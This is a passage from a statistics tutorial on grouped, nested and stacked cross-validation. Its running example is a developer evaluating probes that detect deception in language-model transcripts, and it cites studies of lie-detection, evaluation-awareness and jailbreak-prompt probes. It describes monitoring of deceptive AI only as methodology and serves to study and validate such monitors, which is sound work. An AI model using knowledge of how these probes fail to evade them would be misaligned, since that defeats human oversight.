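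Official test splits did not prevent optimistic estimates because their examples came from the same sources as the training data. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points across five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, so single-class datasets were not the whole explanation.

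A dataset's name is a poor guide to whether it is an independent source. Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets before testing because they used an identical system prompt. When he held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category had similar activations. For jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%.

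### A new topic in an old format

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on lies about one subject detects lies about another. Nyoma collected honest answers and lies about 12 facts each in geography, science and history, then trained a probe on each subject and tested it on the other two. All six cross-subject AUROCs were 1.000.

Every lie came from the same role-play template, which asked the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short direct question. Nyoma himself warns that the probe may have learned this difference in wording instead of anything about deception. He held out the topic, but the format was the same in training and testing, so a probe that only detected the phrase "fiction game" would also have scored 1.000.

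He then ran a harder test, with one set of lies from the role-play template and the other from a bluffing game. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. Nyoma concludes that the signal is not a template artefact. The results are evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but they don't rule out cues that both kinds of lie prompt share, such as length. In a related test across model families, he padded the honest prompts to match the lie prompts. Transfer still worked between two of the three families, but one pairing with the third fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. He could not tell whether length or the padding itself caused the drop.

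In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from content by training a probe to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests, then rewriting user requests in the style of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Training it on both kinds of content in both formats reduced the error rate to 7.2%. The 7.2% comes from a random split of the same four sources, so it does not show how the probe would perform on a fifth source.

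A new dataset may share an artefact with the training data. Kamiński and colleagues used two collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. Both take their answerable questions from trivia sets and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the label coincides with writing style. A word-frequency classifier trained on either collection had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. If all the developer's positives came from instructed deception, then to find out how much the probe relies on the instruction, she would need honest transcripts with a similar instruction or deceptive ones without it.

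### When the held-out scores choose the layer

Holding out a well-chosen group does not prevent selection optimism. In another experiment, Kamiński and colleagues used three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems with a quantity missing, passages that lacked the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. They trained probes on two kinds and tested them on the third. For each held-out kind, they tested every layer and reported the best. For Granite 4.1 8B, the AUROCs were 0.665, 0.900 and 0.770.

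The layer was chosen using the held-out labels, so the paper calls these scores optimistic upper bounds. They still support its argument that transfer between some kinds is weak, because picking the best layer cannot make transfer look worse. But an upper bound is little use to the developer, who wants to show that her probe works.

The same paper measures how much the choice of layer can matter. The researchers trained on one of four datasets and tested on the other three, first with a layer chosen using labels from all four, then with a layer chosen using only the training dataset. For Qwen3.6-27B, the mean AUROC on the other datasets fell from 0.834 to 0.766, though for Granite it rose by 0.004. Part of the fall may come from choosing the layer with less information, but a developer facing a new source would have the same limitation. Fomin's scores may also be slightly high, because he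 picked each model's layer by its average accuracy on the held-out datasets.

### Few groups, and folds without positives

Grouping makes the shortage of data more obvious. When the claim is about new people, Baygin and colleagues count 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units. The developer's 20 positives come in pairs from ten scenarios. If the probe's successes on the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 positives give a recall estimate about as precise as 13 independent ones would. At a correlation of 1, the estimate is only as precise as one from ten independent positives.

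When each group is a whole dataset, the score can depend mostly on which one is left out. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested probes for malicious prompts on 29 datasets, and accuracy on the held-out dataset varied by 0.25 to 0.30 around its average. A class may also be much rarer in one dataset than in another. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a study of software that recognises facial movements, lists one movement with a prevalence of 59% in one dataset and 1% in another. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, would differ greatly between those two datasets even if the classifier worked equally well on both.

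Some folds may have no positives. If the developer assigned her 15 scenarios to five folds at random, one fold would contain no deception about 11% of the time. She can avoid this by spreading the scenarios that contain deception across the folds before she trains anything. If there are too few of these scenarios to give every fold one, she should use fewer folds, because each group can supply positives to only one fold, however many transcripts it contains. Baygin and colleagues put the integrity of groups ahead of class balance, so she should accept uneven folds rather than split a scenario.

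AUROC is undefined in a fold with only one class, but such a fold can still be used to measure recall or the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. Fomin reports recall for the datasets with only malicious prompts and the false-positive rate for those with only harmless ones. Dropping single-class folds can discard most of the evidence. Only seven of the 29 datasets in David and colleagues' study contained both classes, so their average AUROC is computed from those seven.

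Both papers also calculate one AUROC from the pooled out-of-fold predictions, the scores examples received while held out. For the developer, pooling would add 640 pairs to the 160 within folds, and each added pair would compare scores from two different probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, its honest transcripts can outrank the other's deceptive ones, even when each probe ranks its own fold perfectly. She should therefore say which AUROC she is reporting and also give the results for each fold.

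None of this helps if the positives come from only one or two scenarios. With two, each probe tested on deception would have learned it from a single scenario, and the developer would have only two results from which to predict performance on a new one. She could limit her claim to the scenarios she has, or look for more. A few positives from each of several new scenarios would usually help more than many from the same two. Each group must stay together in the inner loop of nested cross-validation, where she chooses the layer and penalty, as well as in the outer loop. Otherwise she may choose the configuration that is best at recognising scenarios.

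## Running nested cross-validation step by step

Once the developer has split her scenarios into folds, she can search for a layer and a penalty strength. Nested cross-validation lets her use all 60 transcripts for both the search and the test. She sets one fold aside, runs the entire search on the rest, tests the best combination on the fold she set aside, and repeats this for every fold.

Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, separated two uses of cross-validation, choosing a model and assessing it. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, credit Stone as the first to distinguish the two clearly. They equate nested cross-validation with his assessment of a choice made by cross-validation. Stone also described a "double cross-validation", which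 uses both of its loops to select a model. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, treat "double" and "nested" as synonyms, so a reader who sees "double cross-validation" has to check whether the outer loop is used for selection.

Varma and Simon arrived at the same method in 2006 by treating the search for settings as part of training. The training procedure then takes in labelled data and returns one finished classifier, so ordinary cross-validation can test it like any other. The inner loop, which searches for the settings, is one step of that training procedure.

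### The algorithm

For the developer, the steps are:

1. Divide the 15 scenarios into five outer folds of three, each with four deceptive and eight honest transcripts. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Divide the other 12 scenarios into four inner folds with the same class counts.
3. For each of the 120 configurations, train a probe on three inner folds and test it on the fourth. Repeat until each inner fold has been the test set, and average the four AUROCs.
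4. Choose the configuration with the highest average.
5. Train a probe with that configuration on all 48 transcripts in the inner folds, and test it once on the outer fold from step 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds. Report the average of the five outer AUROCs.
7. Run the search once more on all 60 transcripts, using five folds, and train the final probe on all 60 with the winning configuration.

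In pseudocode, with the search as a function:

```
search(data, folds):
    for each configuration c:
        for each fold v:
            train c on data without v
            score[c, v] = AUROC on v
    return the c with the highest average score

for each outer fold T:
    c = search(all data without T, 4 inner folds)
    probe = train c on all data without T
    outer[T] = AUROC of probe on T
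report the average of outer

c = search(all data, 5 folds)
final probe = train c on all data
```

The developer should decide in advance how to break ties in step 4. The four inner test folds contain 4 × 32 = 128 pairs of a deceptive and an honest transcript, so the average AUROC moves in steps of about 0.008, and two of the 120 configurations could easily tie for first place. Baygin and colleagues suggest taking the simpler configuration, which for a probe could mean the one with the stronger penalty.

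The search in steps 2 to 6 takes 5 × 4 × 120 = 2,400 fits, and the outer tests need five refits. Step 7 adds 5 × 120 = 600 fits and one final fit, for a total of 3,006. This is practical for probes because the developer can run the language model over each transcript once and save the activations from all 30 layers. At 0.01 seconds per fit, which Baygin and colleagues assume in an illustration with 100 examples, the whole analysis would take half a minute.

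She can avoid about 40% of the fits by using the same five folds throughout. A probe trained without folds 1 and 2 can be tested on fold 2 when fold 1 is the outer fold, and on fold 1 when fold 2 is, so half of the 2,400 fits are duplicates. The five refits are also among the 600 fits in step 7. That leaves 1,801 distinct fits. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) removes similar duplicates from a different method, also called nested cross-validation, that computes an interval around an error estimate.

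### What belongs inside the loops

In step 3, "train a probe" covers everything that learns from the data, including rescaling, feature selection and any reweighting of the classes. Baygin and colleagues say to refit all of these on every inner training set, refit them on the full outer training set after choosing the configuration, and carry nothing over from one outer fold to the next. Krstajic and colleagues are slightly less strict. They accept removing features that barely vary before making the folds, since this does not use the labels, but they acknowledge that others disagree. The developer can avoid the question by removing these features inside the loops, which takes almost no extra effort.

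Choices between alternatives go into the grid. If she wants to compare two ways of averaging over tokens, she should include both and search 240 configurations, which takes 4,800 inner fits, instead of picking one in a quick trial beforehand. Some choices, such as which of three definitions of deception to use, do not fit in a grid. Each definition changes the labels, so the AUROCs measure different things and the highest is not necessarily the best. She has to choose the definition on other grounds before she looks at any score.

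A mistake that stays within the outer training set does less damage than one that lets the outer test fold influence the choice of configuration. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes software that selects features on each outer training set before the inner search begins. The examples in the inner test folds have already influenced the features, so the inner scores are probably too high, and the search may settle on a poor configuration. The outer test fold's score is still a fair test of the chosen configuration, because that fold influenced neither the feature selection nor the search.

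The same applies to an inner loop that ignores groups. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent correctness, keeps groups together in its five outer folds but balances its three inner folds only by class. Baygin and colleagues warn that this combination can favour settings that exploit similarities within a group, even though the outer score stays free of leakage. The developer's outer score might then be lower than it could have been, but it would not mislead her.

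*Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) seems to have the more serious problem. The researchers used ten outer and five inner folds. They gathered the best settings from all ten outer training sets, trained models with each of them, and evaluated these models on every test fold. But the settings chosen with fold 1 held out came from a search that included fold 2, so fold 2 is not unseen data for them. Of the 100 pairings of an outer training set's settings with a test fold, only ten test the settings on data their search did not use. The paper presents this design as a way to reduce bias, and averaging over several good settings probably does cause less optimism than reporting the best one.

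### When the outer folds choose different configurations

The developer may find that her five outer folds lead to five different configurations. This does not invalidate the estimate, because she is testing the procedure that finds a configuration. Wainer and Cawley explain that nested cross-validation doesn't produce a single best configuration or affect the one that goes into use. The developer gets that configuration from step 7, flat cross-validation on all the data, and ignores the optimistic score that comes with it.

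She should not keep the probe from the highest-scoring outer fold. Each outer fold has only 32 pairs, so a useless probe's AUROC on it has a standard error of about 0.18, and the best of five such scores would average about 0.71. Choosing a probe by its outer score would bring back the optimistic bias that she added the outer loop to remove.

Krstajic and colleagues stress that a nested estimate describes a model together with the protocol that selected it. In their example, one search covers three values of a setting and another covers 17, and both select the same model. The two nested estimates will generally differ, because the searches may select different values in the outer folds. The search in step 7 should therefore resemble the inner searches as closely as possible. The developer uses five folds in step 7 because the ten scenarios with deception divide evenly into five, and four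 in the inner loop because the eight left in each outer training set divide evenly into four. The final search also trains its probes on 48 transcripts instead of 36, which should, if anything, slightly improve the choice.

The setting that cross-validation selects often changes with the random split. Krstajic and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation 50 times on the same 322 chemicals, changing only the split, to choose the number of components (combinations of the original variables) in a model that predicts toxicity. The selected number ranged from 10 to 15, and the most common choice, 13, came up in 23 of the 50 runs. The choice was also unstable on a larger dataset of 4,126 compounds, where the model predicted melting point and the selected number ranged from 34 to 60.

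Instability can mean that several configurations are equally good. Barnard notes that when features are correlated, a small change in the data can make a selection method swap one feature for a near-equivalent, although the underlying signal is the same. Neighbouring layers of a language model are probably interchangeable in this way. Instability can also mean that the labels contain too little information to tell good configurations from bad ones, in which case the selection is mostly down to chance.

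When outer folds select different layers, the inner scores can help the developer judge whether the layers work about equally well or one was selected by chance. Suppose one outer fold selects layer 14 and another selects layer 22. If both layers have high average scores in all five inner searches, the choice hardly matters for performance, although she has no basis for claiming that the model represents deception at layer 14 in particular. If layer 22 scores well in one search and near 0.5 in the others, she is probably fitting noise.

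Agreement between folds is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two outer training sets share 36 of their 48 transcripts. A layer that separates those 36 by luck has an advantage in both searches. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the inner loop consistently chose five to eight dimensions from ten options up to 16. The nested AUROC was 0.905 for one model and 0.788 for the other, compared with 0.910 and 0.761 when the number of dimensions was fixed at eight. The paper concludes that selection did not inflate its scores. This is reassuring about the number of dimensions, but the protocol describes an inner search over dimensions only, so it could not reveal optimism from the choice of layer.

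### How many folds, how many repeats, and which average

Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten folds when examples are independent. Krstajic and colleagues used ten folds in both the inner and outer loops, and saw no substantial difference when they tried five on some of their datasets. They knew of no research on whether the two loops should use the same number of folds.

With ten scenarios that contain deception, the developer could use up to ten outer folds. Each probe would then train on more transcripts than with five folds, but each test fold would have fewer pairs of deceptive and honest transcripts to compare. Five of the ten folds would have 2 deceptive and 2 honest transcripts, or 4 pairs each, and the other five would have 2 deceptive and 6 honest transcripts, or 12 pairs each. The total would be 80 pairs, compared with 160 for five folds, so five folds are a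 better compromise for her.

There is no consensus on stratification, which means giving each fold the same class proportions. Krstajic and colleagues stratify the outer folds but not the inner ones, because they repeat the inner search many times and think the imbalances average out. A developer who runs the inner search only once should stratify both sets of folds.

The error estimate from a single run of nested cross-validation can be far from the average over many runs. Krstajic and colleagues repeated nested cross-validation 50 times on a dataset of 79 compounds, labelled by whether they cross from the blood into the brain. The estimated error ranged from about 13% to 23%, or roughly 10 to 18 misclassified compounds. The data and the grid were the same every time, so a researcher who ran it once could have reported either figure in good faith. Krstajic and colleagues recommend reporting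 the mean, minimum and maximum over repeats.

The range shows how much the result depends on the split. They also say that the selected model's error on a large sample could be anywhere in that range, but this reads too much into it. The range tends to widen with more repeats, since further runs can only extend the extremes, and it leaves out the uncertainty from having only these 79 compounds. At an error rate of 18%, a test on 79 independent compounds has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

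Repeats also multiply the number of fits. Krstajic and colleagues repeated both loops 50 times, which for a grid of 100 penalty strengths means 25 million combinations of training set and penalty. The developer could repeat only the outer procedure, say 20 times with newly drawn scenario folds. Each run takes 2,405 fits, so 20 runs would take 48,100 fits, or about eight minutes at the assumed speed.

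She also has to decide how to combine the results from the folds. Pooling the out-of-fold scores into one AUROC is riskier here than in flat cross-validation, because the probes may have different layers and penalties as well as different training data. A strongly penalised probe might score its honest transcripts at about 0.32 and its deceptive ones at about 0.35. A weakly penalised one might score its honest transcripts at 0.05 and a deceptive one that is hard to detect at 0.30. In the pooled ranking, that deceptive transcript falls below every honest one from the first probe.

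Baygin and colleagues generally prefer pooled predictions as the main result, because readers can recompute every metric from them. That is a good reason to pool counts, such as the number of deceptive transcripts flagged at thresholds set inside each outer training set. For AUROC, the developer should average over folds, which gives each pair equal weight because her folds all have 32 pairs.

### Why the nested estimate was too pessimistic on noise

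Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on simulated datasets like those they used for the flat version, with 40 samples and 6,000 features. Their outer loop left out one sample at a time. For shrunken centroids on pure noise, the nested error averaged 54.2%, a few points above the true error of 50.0% but much closer to it than the flat estimate of 37.8%. They tested the support vector machine on data in which ten features differed between the classes. Its nested error averaged 35.3%, also a few points above the true error of 32.0%.

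They attribute both gaps to the size of the training set, because each outer classifier learned from 39 samples and the final one from 40. Training set size cannot explain the gaps on noise, because the features don't predict the class and the true error is 50% whether the classifier learns from 39 samples or 40.

The explanation is doubtful even for the data with signal. Forty samples lowered the error from 50%, the rate for guessing, to 32%, an average of 0.45 points per sample. For the explanation to hold, the fortieth sample would have had to lower the error by 3.3 points, although it would normally contribute less than the average. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, since Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets for each simulation.

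The likelier cause is what Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call distributional bias. Removing one example tilts the training set towards the other class. If N examples have labels of 0 or 1 with average μ, then leaving out an example with label y gives a training set with average label

(Nμ − y) / (N − 1)

With 20 samples in each class, leaving out one positive sample makes the training set 48.7% positive, and leaving out one negative makes it 51.3% positive. The held-out sample therefore always belongs to the class that is slightly rarer in training. When the features carry little information, many classifiers tend to predict the more common class, which here is always the wrong one.

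Austin and colleagues showed how large the effect can be with a dummy classifier that ignores the features and outputs minus the average training label. Under leave-one-out, it has a perfect AUROC of 1. On random data, where any fair test gives 0.5, penalised logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23 under leave-one-out, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier had 0.48. Nesting did not help when the outer loop left out one example at a time, as the AUROC was below chance whether the inner loop used leave-one-out or five folds.

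This explanation of Varma and Simon's figures is an inference, but a rough calculation supports it. The shrunken centroids classifier assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average. An average of 19 noisy samples is noisier than an average of 20, so it tends to lie slightly further from any new sample. Over 6,000 independent features, these small differences add up. If the classifier used every feature at full weight, a held-out sample would be nearer to the wrong class's average about 62% of the time. Shrinkage reduces the influence of the features and brings this figure back towards 50%, so an average of 54.2% over many tuned classifiers is roughly as expected.

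Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, described the same kind of bias earlier, but found that it can be much larger and more frequent for AUROC than for error rate, where it is severe only in quite restricted situations. Varma and Simon measured error rate, so the tilt may have affected their results less. For the support vector machine on data with signal, the tilt and the missing sample may both have contributed. If the tilt did matter, it also affected the flat leave-one-out estimate for the support vector machine on noise, and the selection optimism there was larger than the 8.3 points Varma and Simon measured.

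The bias disappears if every training set has the same class proportions. Austin and colleagues achieve this by using exact stratification where the class sizes make this possible, or by leaving out one example at a time and also removing a randomly chosen training example of the opposite class. On 49 public datasets, each cut to 50 examples, the second method raised the median AUROC of penalised logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

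The developer's folds already meet the condition, because each outer training set has 16 deceptive and 32 honest transcripts. If she had left out one scenario at a time, her training sets would have been 32.1% deceptive when the omitted scenario contained deception and 35.7% when it didn't. That difference would have biased a pooled AUROC downwards.

The inner folds need the same care, because the bias also distorts the choice of penalty. In Austin and colleagues' simulations on random data, leave-one-out cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0 at the strongest penalties and 0.48 at the weakest, although all the classifiers were equally useless. A developer who tuned the penalty this way would tend to choose too weak a penalty.

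### Whether flat cross-validation is good enough

Wainer and Cawley argue that nested cross-validation is usually unnecessary for choosing a classification algorithm. Cawley also co-wrote the 2010 work on selection bias, and the two don't dispute that flat scores are optimistic. They argue that optimistic scores can still rank the candidates correctly if the optimism is about the same for all of them.

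One study compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. It split each dataset in half six times, used flat and nested cross-validation on one half to choose an algorithm, and measured the accuracy of the two choices on the other half. The two methods chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with 8% expected from random choices. When the choice was limited to three of the strongest algorithms, the methods agreed 71% of the time.

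When the choices differed, the loss in accuracy was usually small. Wainer and Cawley treated a difference as irrelevant if it was smaller than the error in the nested estimate, and the average difference was 0.4 percentage points below that threshold. This is a lenient standard for small datasets, where the nested estimate can be far off. But the test could detect a difference that mattered, because the loss from always using a random forest, with no selection, exceeded the threshold by 1.1 points on average.

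The result is good evidence about how to choose an algorithm, but not about how to report its accuracy. An optimistic figure misleads anyone who relies on it, even if the chosen algorithm is the right one. The difference between flat and nested scores depends on the data. Krstajic and colleagues found nearly identical errors for one set of chemical descriptors, but significant differences for at least four others.

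Wainer and Cawley tested algorithms with at most three settings to tune, and they are less confident in their claim when the algorithms being compared have very different numbers of settings. They do not recommend flat scores to researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. In their data, gradient boosting, which had the most settings, ranked third by nested scores and first by flat ones.

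Nested cross-validation would give the developer a more accurate estimate of how well her probe works, but it would not change the probe, because she is not choosing between algorithms and her final configuration comes from a flat search either way. She could skip the inner loop only if she fixed the layer, the penalty and every other setting before looking at the data, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did in their main experiments. She would then need five fits for the test and one for the final probe.

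## Testing stacked ensembles

So far, the developer's search has kept one layer out of 30. She could instead train a probe on every layer and use stacking, in which a second model, called the combiner, learns from the labelled data how to combine the probes' scores. The models that supply the scores, here the 30 probes, are called base models. The developer no longer has to pick a layer, but the combiner's weights can overfit the same 60 transcripts.

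### How stacking works

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, introduced the method. With a fixed penalty strength and five folds, the developer would take these steps:

1. For each layer, train a probe on four folds and score the transcripts in the fifth. Repeat until every transcript has an out-of-fold score from every layer.
2. Fit the combiner on the resulting table of 60 rows and 30 columns, with the true labels as the target.
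3. Retrain all 30 probes on all 60 transcripts.
4. To judge a new transcript, score it with the 30 retrained probes and pass the scores to the combiner.

Wolpert left out one example at a time instead of a fifth of the data, but the steps are otherwise the same. He pointed out that two familiar methods are special cases of stacking. If the combiner puts all its weight on the column with the smallest error, stacking amounts to choosing the best model by cross-validation. If the combiner ignores the labels and weights every column equally, stacking is a plain average. Wolpert called both combiners "extraordinarily dumb" and expected more sophisticated ones to do better, perhaps much better. But he mostly assumed noiseless data, and noise makes a sophisticated combiner risky.

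The usual combiner today is a weighted sum with no negative weights. Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2023), in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*, credit Leo Breiman with demonstrating its usefulness in 1996. In 2007, van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard, in *Super Learner*, gave stacking its other common name and built on earlier theory about cross-validation. The weights are the solution to

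minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₗ wₗ zᵢₗ)², with every wₗ ≥ 0

where yᵢ is 1 for a deceptive transcript and 0 for an honest one, and zᵢₗ is the out-of-fold score that layer l gives transcript i. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026), in *Super Learner*, a tutorial for medical researchers, then divide the weights by their total, so that the stack's score is a weighted average of the base models' scores.

The combiner should receive scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 1999) reports that stacking classifiers worked best when the combiner could use each model's confidence. The scores also need a common scale. In *Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking*, Thapa, Katwal and colleagues (2026) recalibrated each base model first, because otherwise the most overconfident one could dominate the stack even if it was inaccurate. In their case, recalibration made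 the weights comparable but did not change the test score.

### Thirty weights from 16 positives

When the developer tests her stack, the combiner in each outer fold has to learn 30 weights from 48 transcripts. Sixteen of those transcripts are deceptive, which is about one deceptive transcript for every two weights.

Suppose again that none of the probes can detect deception. If the weights can take any value, including negative ones, each column of noise will explain on average 1/47 of the variation in the 48 labels. Thirty columns will explain 30/47, or 64%. With a third of the labels positive, the average deceptive transcript will score about 2.8 standard deviations above the average honest one, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98. The same stack would have an AUROC of 0.50 on new transcripts.

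The same kind of calculation gives the expected AUROC for other ways of combining 30 useless probes, when the developer scores the combination on the 48 transcripts that determined it:

| Combination | Independent scores | Scores correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best single layer | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Non-negative weights | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Unrestricted weights | 0.98 | 0.98 |

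These figures assume normally distributed noise and the same correlation between every pair of layers, and the 0.59 is a rough approximation. Correlation between layers greatly reduces the optimism from choosing one layer, but not the optimism from unrestricted weights. With unrestricted weights, the combiner can subtract one layer's score from its neighbour's to remove their shared noise, then fit the remaining differences to the labels. Non-negative weights prevent this subtraction. When the layers are highly correlated, most of the non-negative weights come out as zero and the stack relies on one or two layers, so its performance estimate is barely more optimistic than the estimate from picking the best layer.

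Negative weights can be legitimate when one layer carries the same noise as a good layer but no signal, because subtracting it improves the score. But the developer would need far more than 48 transcripts to distinguish this from a chance pattern.

A penalty on the combiner's weights is a compromise between a plain average and an unconstrained combiner. If the layers' scores are similar and on the same scale, a strong penalty on the squared weights makes the weights small and nearly equal, so the stack ranks cases much as a plain average would. A weak penalty leaves the combiner nearly unconstrained. The penalty's strength is another setting that the developer must either fix in advance or tune inside the cross-validation loops.

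An equal-weight average has no weights to fit, so the weighting cannot overfit. Averaging helps more when the probes make different mistakes. If every probe had an AUROC of 0.75, averaging all 30 would raise it to 0.83 if their noise were correlated at 0.5, but only to 0.77 if it were correlated at 0.8. Averaging can also lower performance. If only five of the 30 probes had an AUROC of 0.75, the rest were no better than chance, and the noise were correlated at 0.8, the average would have an AUROC of 0.55. The developer can reduce this risk by averaging over a smaller block of layers that worked in earlier studies, as long as she chooses the block before seeing her own results.

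Thapa and colleagues trained five different neural networks on 199 photographs to outline sand boils, places where water seeping under a levee comes up through the ground. On 46 test photographs, the stack's overlap with the true outlines was 0.681 (1 is perfect), against 0.694 for the best single network. They tried eight types of combiner, and none beat that network. They attribute this to the correlation between the networks' errors, which averaged 0.894 even though the five architectures were chosen to be as different as possible. The errors of thirty probes on neighbouring layers of one language model may well be more correlated.

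### Where a stack's optimism comes from

The out-of-fold scores in step 1 are essential because a probe with thousands of activation values as input can separate 48 transcripts almost perfectly at any layer, whether or not that layer contains anything useful. If the developer instead trained the combiner on each probe's scores for its own training transcripts, all 30 columns would look excellent, and the combiner would have no basis for favouring the layers that work on new transcripts. The stack itself would be worse, and its apparent score would be misleading.

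Out-of-fold scores are a fair basis for setting the combiner's weights, but they can't also give a fair estimate of the stack's performance. Although each base model scores only transcripts it wasn't trained on, the combiner is fitted using all the labels. The optimism in the table above comes from this step alone. The sand-boil group made a similar mistake with an earlier ensemble, tuning its weights on the same images they used to report its accuracy.

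One shortcut is to keep the table of out-of-fold scores and cross-validate only the combiner, fitting it on some rows and testing it on the others. This takes little compute and removes part of the bias, but some remains because the rows are not independent. Suppose transcripts A and B are in different folds. The probe that scored A was trained on B, so A's score depends slightly on B's label. If the combiner is then fitted on A's row and tested on B, B's label has already indirectly influenced the fit.

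Tuning the base models on the same folds adds another selection step. If the developer picks each base model's penalty by its out-of-fold AUROC and then passes the winning scores to the combiner, she has chosen those scores partly because they happen to agree with the labels by chance. The combiner will tend to give them too much weight.

The last source is the library, the set of base models in the stack. The developer might drop ten layers that scored badly, add a second type of probe when the first stack disappoints, or try six combiners and keep the best. No loop she runs afterwards can remove the influence of these choices, and the same is true of her informal trials before she settled on a grid.

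Even the advice in tutorials can lead to this mistake. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez rightly say that only the outer loop gives a valid estimate of a stack's performance, but they also recommend using the outer loop to select the best combiner. A developer who did that and then reported the selected combiner's outer score would again be reporting the highest of several noisy scores.

### An outer loop around the whole stack

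The remedy is the one that worked for choosing a single layer. The developer treats everything in steps 1 to 3 as one training procedure and runs it from the beginning in each outer fold. In pseudocode:

```
fit_stack(data, folds):
    for each fold v:
        for each layer l:
            probe = train layer l on data without v
            Z[transcripts in v, l] = scores of probe on v
    combiner = fit weights on Z and the labels
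    for each layer l:
        base[l] = train layer l on all of data
    return base and combiner

for each outer fold T:
    stack = fit_stack(all data without T, 4 inner folds)
    outer[T] = AUROC of stack on T
report the average of outer

final stack = fit_stack(all data, 5 folds)
```

As before, each scenario must stay within a single fold in both loops. With the penalty strength fixed, each outer fold takes 4 × 30 = 120 fits for the out-of-fold scores, one for the combiner and 30 to retrain the probes, for a total of 151. The five outer folds take 755 fits and the final stack takes 181, which makes 936 overall.

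If the developer also wants to tune the penalties, she has two valid options. She can choose the penalty within the "train layer l" step, using a small cross-validation inside each training set. With three folds for these innermost searches and four for the retrained probes, the total is 2,071 fits per outer fold, which is still quick for probes. Alternatively, she can treat each of the 120 combinations of layer and penalty as a separate base model, which is how super learner software usually handles tuning. That takes only 601 fits per outer fold, but the combiner then has 120 weights to estimate from 48 transcripts.

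If the developer wants to compare several combiners, or a stack with a single layer, that comparison also belongs inside `fit_stack`. Phillips and colleagues recommend treating the stack as another candidate alongside its base models and keeping the candidate with the best cross-validated score. To score the stack fairly, the developer has to build a smaller stack inside each inner fold, which adds another level of cross-validation.

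If the developer uses a plain average, with the layers, the penalty and the equal weights fixed in advance, she has nothing left to choose, so flat cross-validation gives a fair score. She would need 150 fits for the test and 30 for the final probes.

### Stacking with 50 to 200 observations

Mnich, Kitlas Golińska and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning*, tested stacked ensembles on datasets about the size of the developer's. They generated 100 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (50, 100, 150 and 200 observations), all with 5,000 variables and two classes of roughly equal size. The base models were six standard learning algorithms, each using the 100 variables that differed most between the classes. The researchers included this selection step because it overfits easily and would expose any bias in the validation.

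They compared six ways of combining the base models and several ways of scoring the result. Nested cross-validation used ten folds in each loop. They also tried a bootstrap correction, which refits only the combiner, on random resamples of the out-of-fold predictions, and tests it on the observations that each resample omits. Because the data were artificial, they could draw new observations and measure each stack's true performance. The table shows the mean AUROC for three of the six combinations:

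| Observations | Combination | Scored on the predictions that fitted it | Bootstrap correction | Nested cross-validation | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Non-negative weights | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 50 | Best single model | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 50 | Plain average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 100 | Non-negative weights | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 100 | Best single model | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
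| 100 | Plain average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 200 | Non-negative weights | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 200 | Best single model | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 200 | Plain average | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Mnich and colleagues conclude that stacking needed at least 100 observations to beat the best single model and at least 200 to beat a plain average. The first claim overstates the benefit of stacking. At 100 observations, stacking led the best single model by 0.01 in nested cross-validation, which is no larger than the uncertainty they give for these mean scores, and on new data the two were level at every size in the table. Stacking's advantage over the plain average at 200 observations is clearer, at about 0.02 on new data.

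The developer would probably need more data than these thresholds suggest. The artificial datasets had about as many positives as negatives, so 200 observations included around 100 positives, but she has only 20. The combiner in the study had six weights to learn, but hers has 30.

More sophisticated combiners did not help. A random forest, the most flexible combiner in the study, performed worst. With 50 observations, its AUROC on new data was 0.56, compared with 0.64 for the average. Wolpert expected the opposite for noiseless problems.

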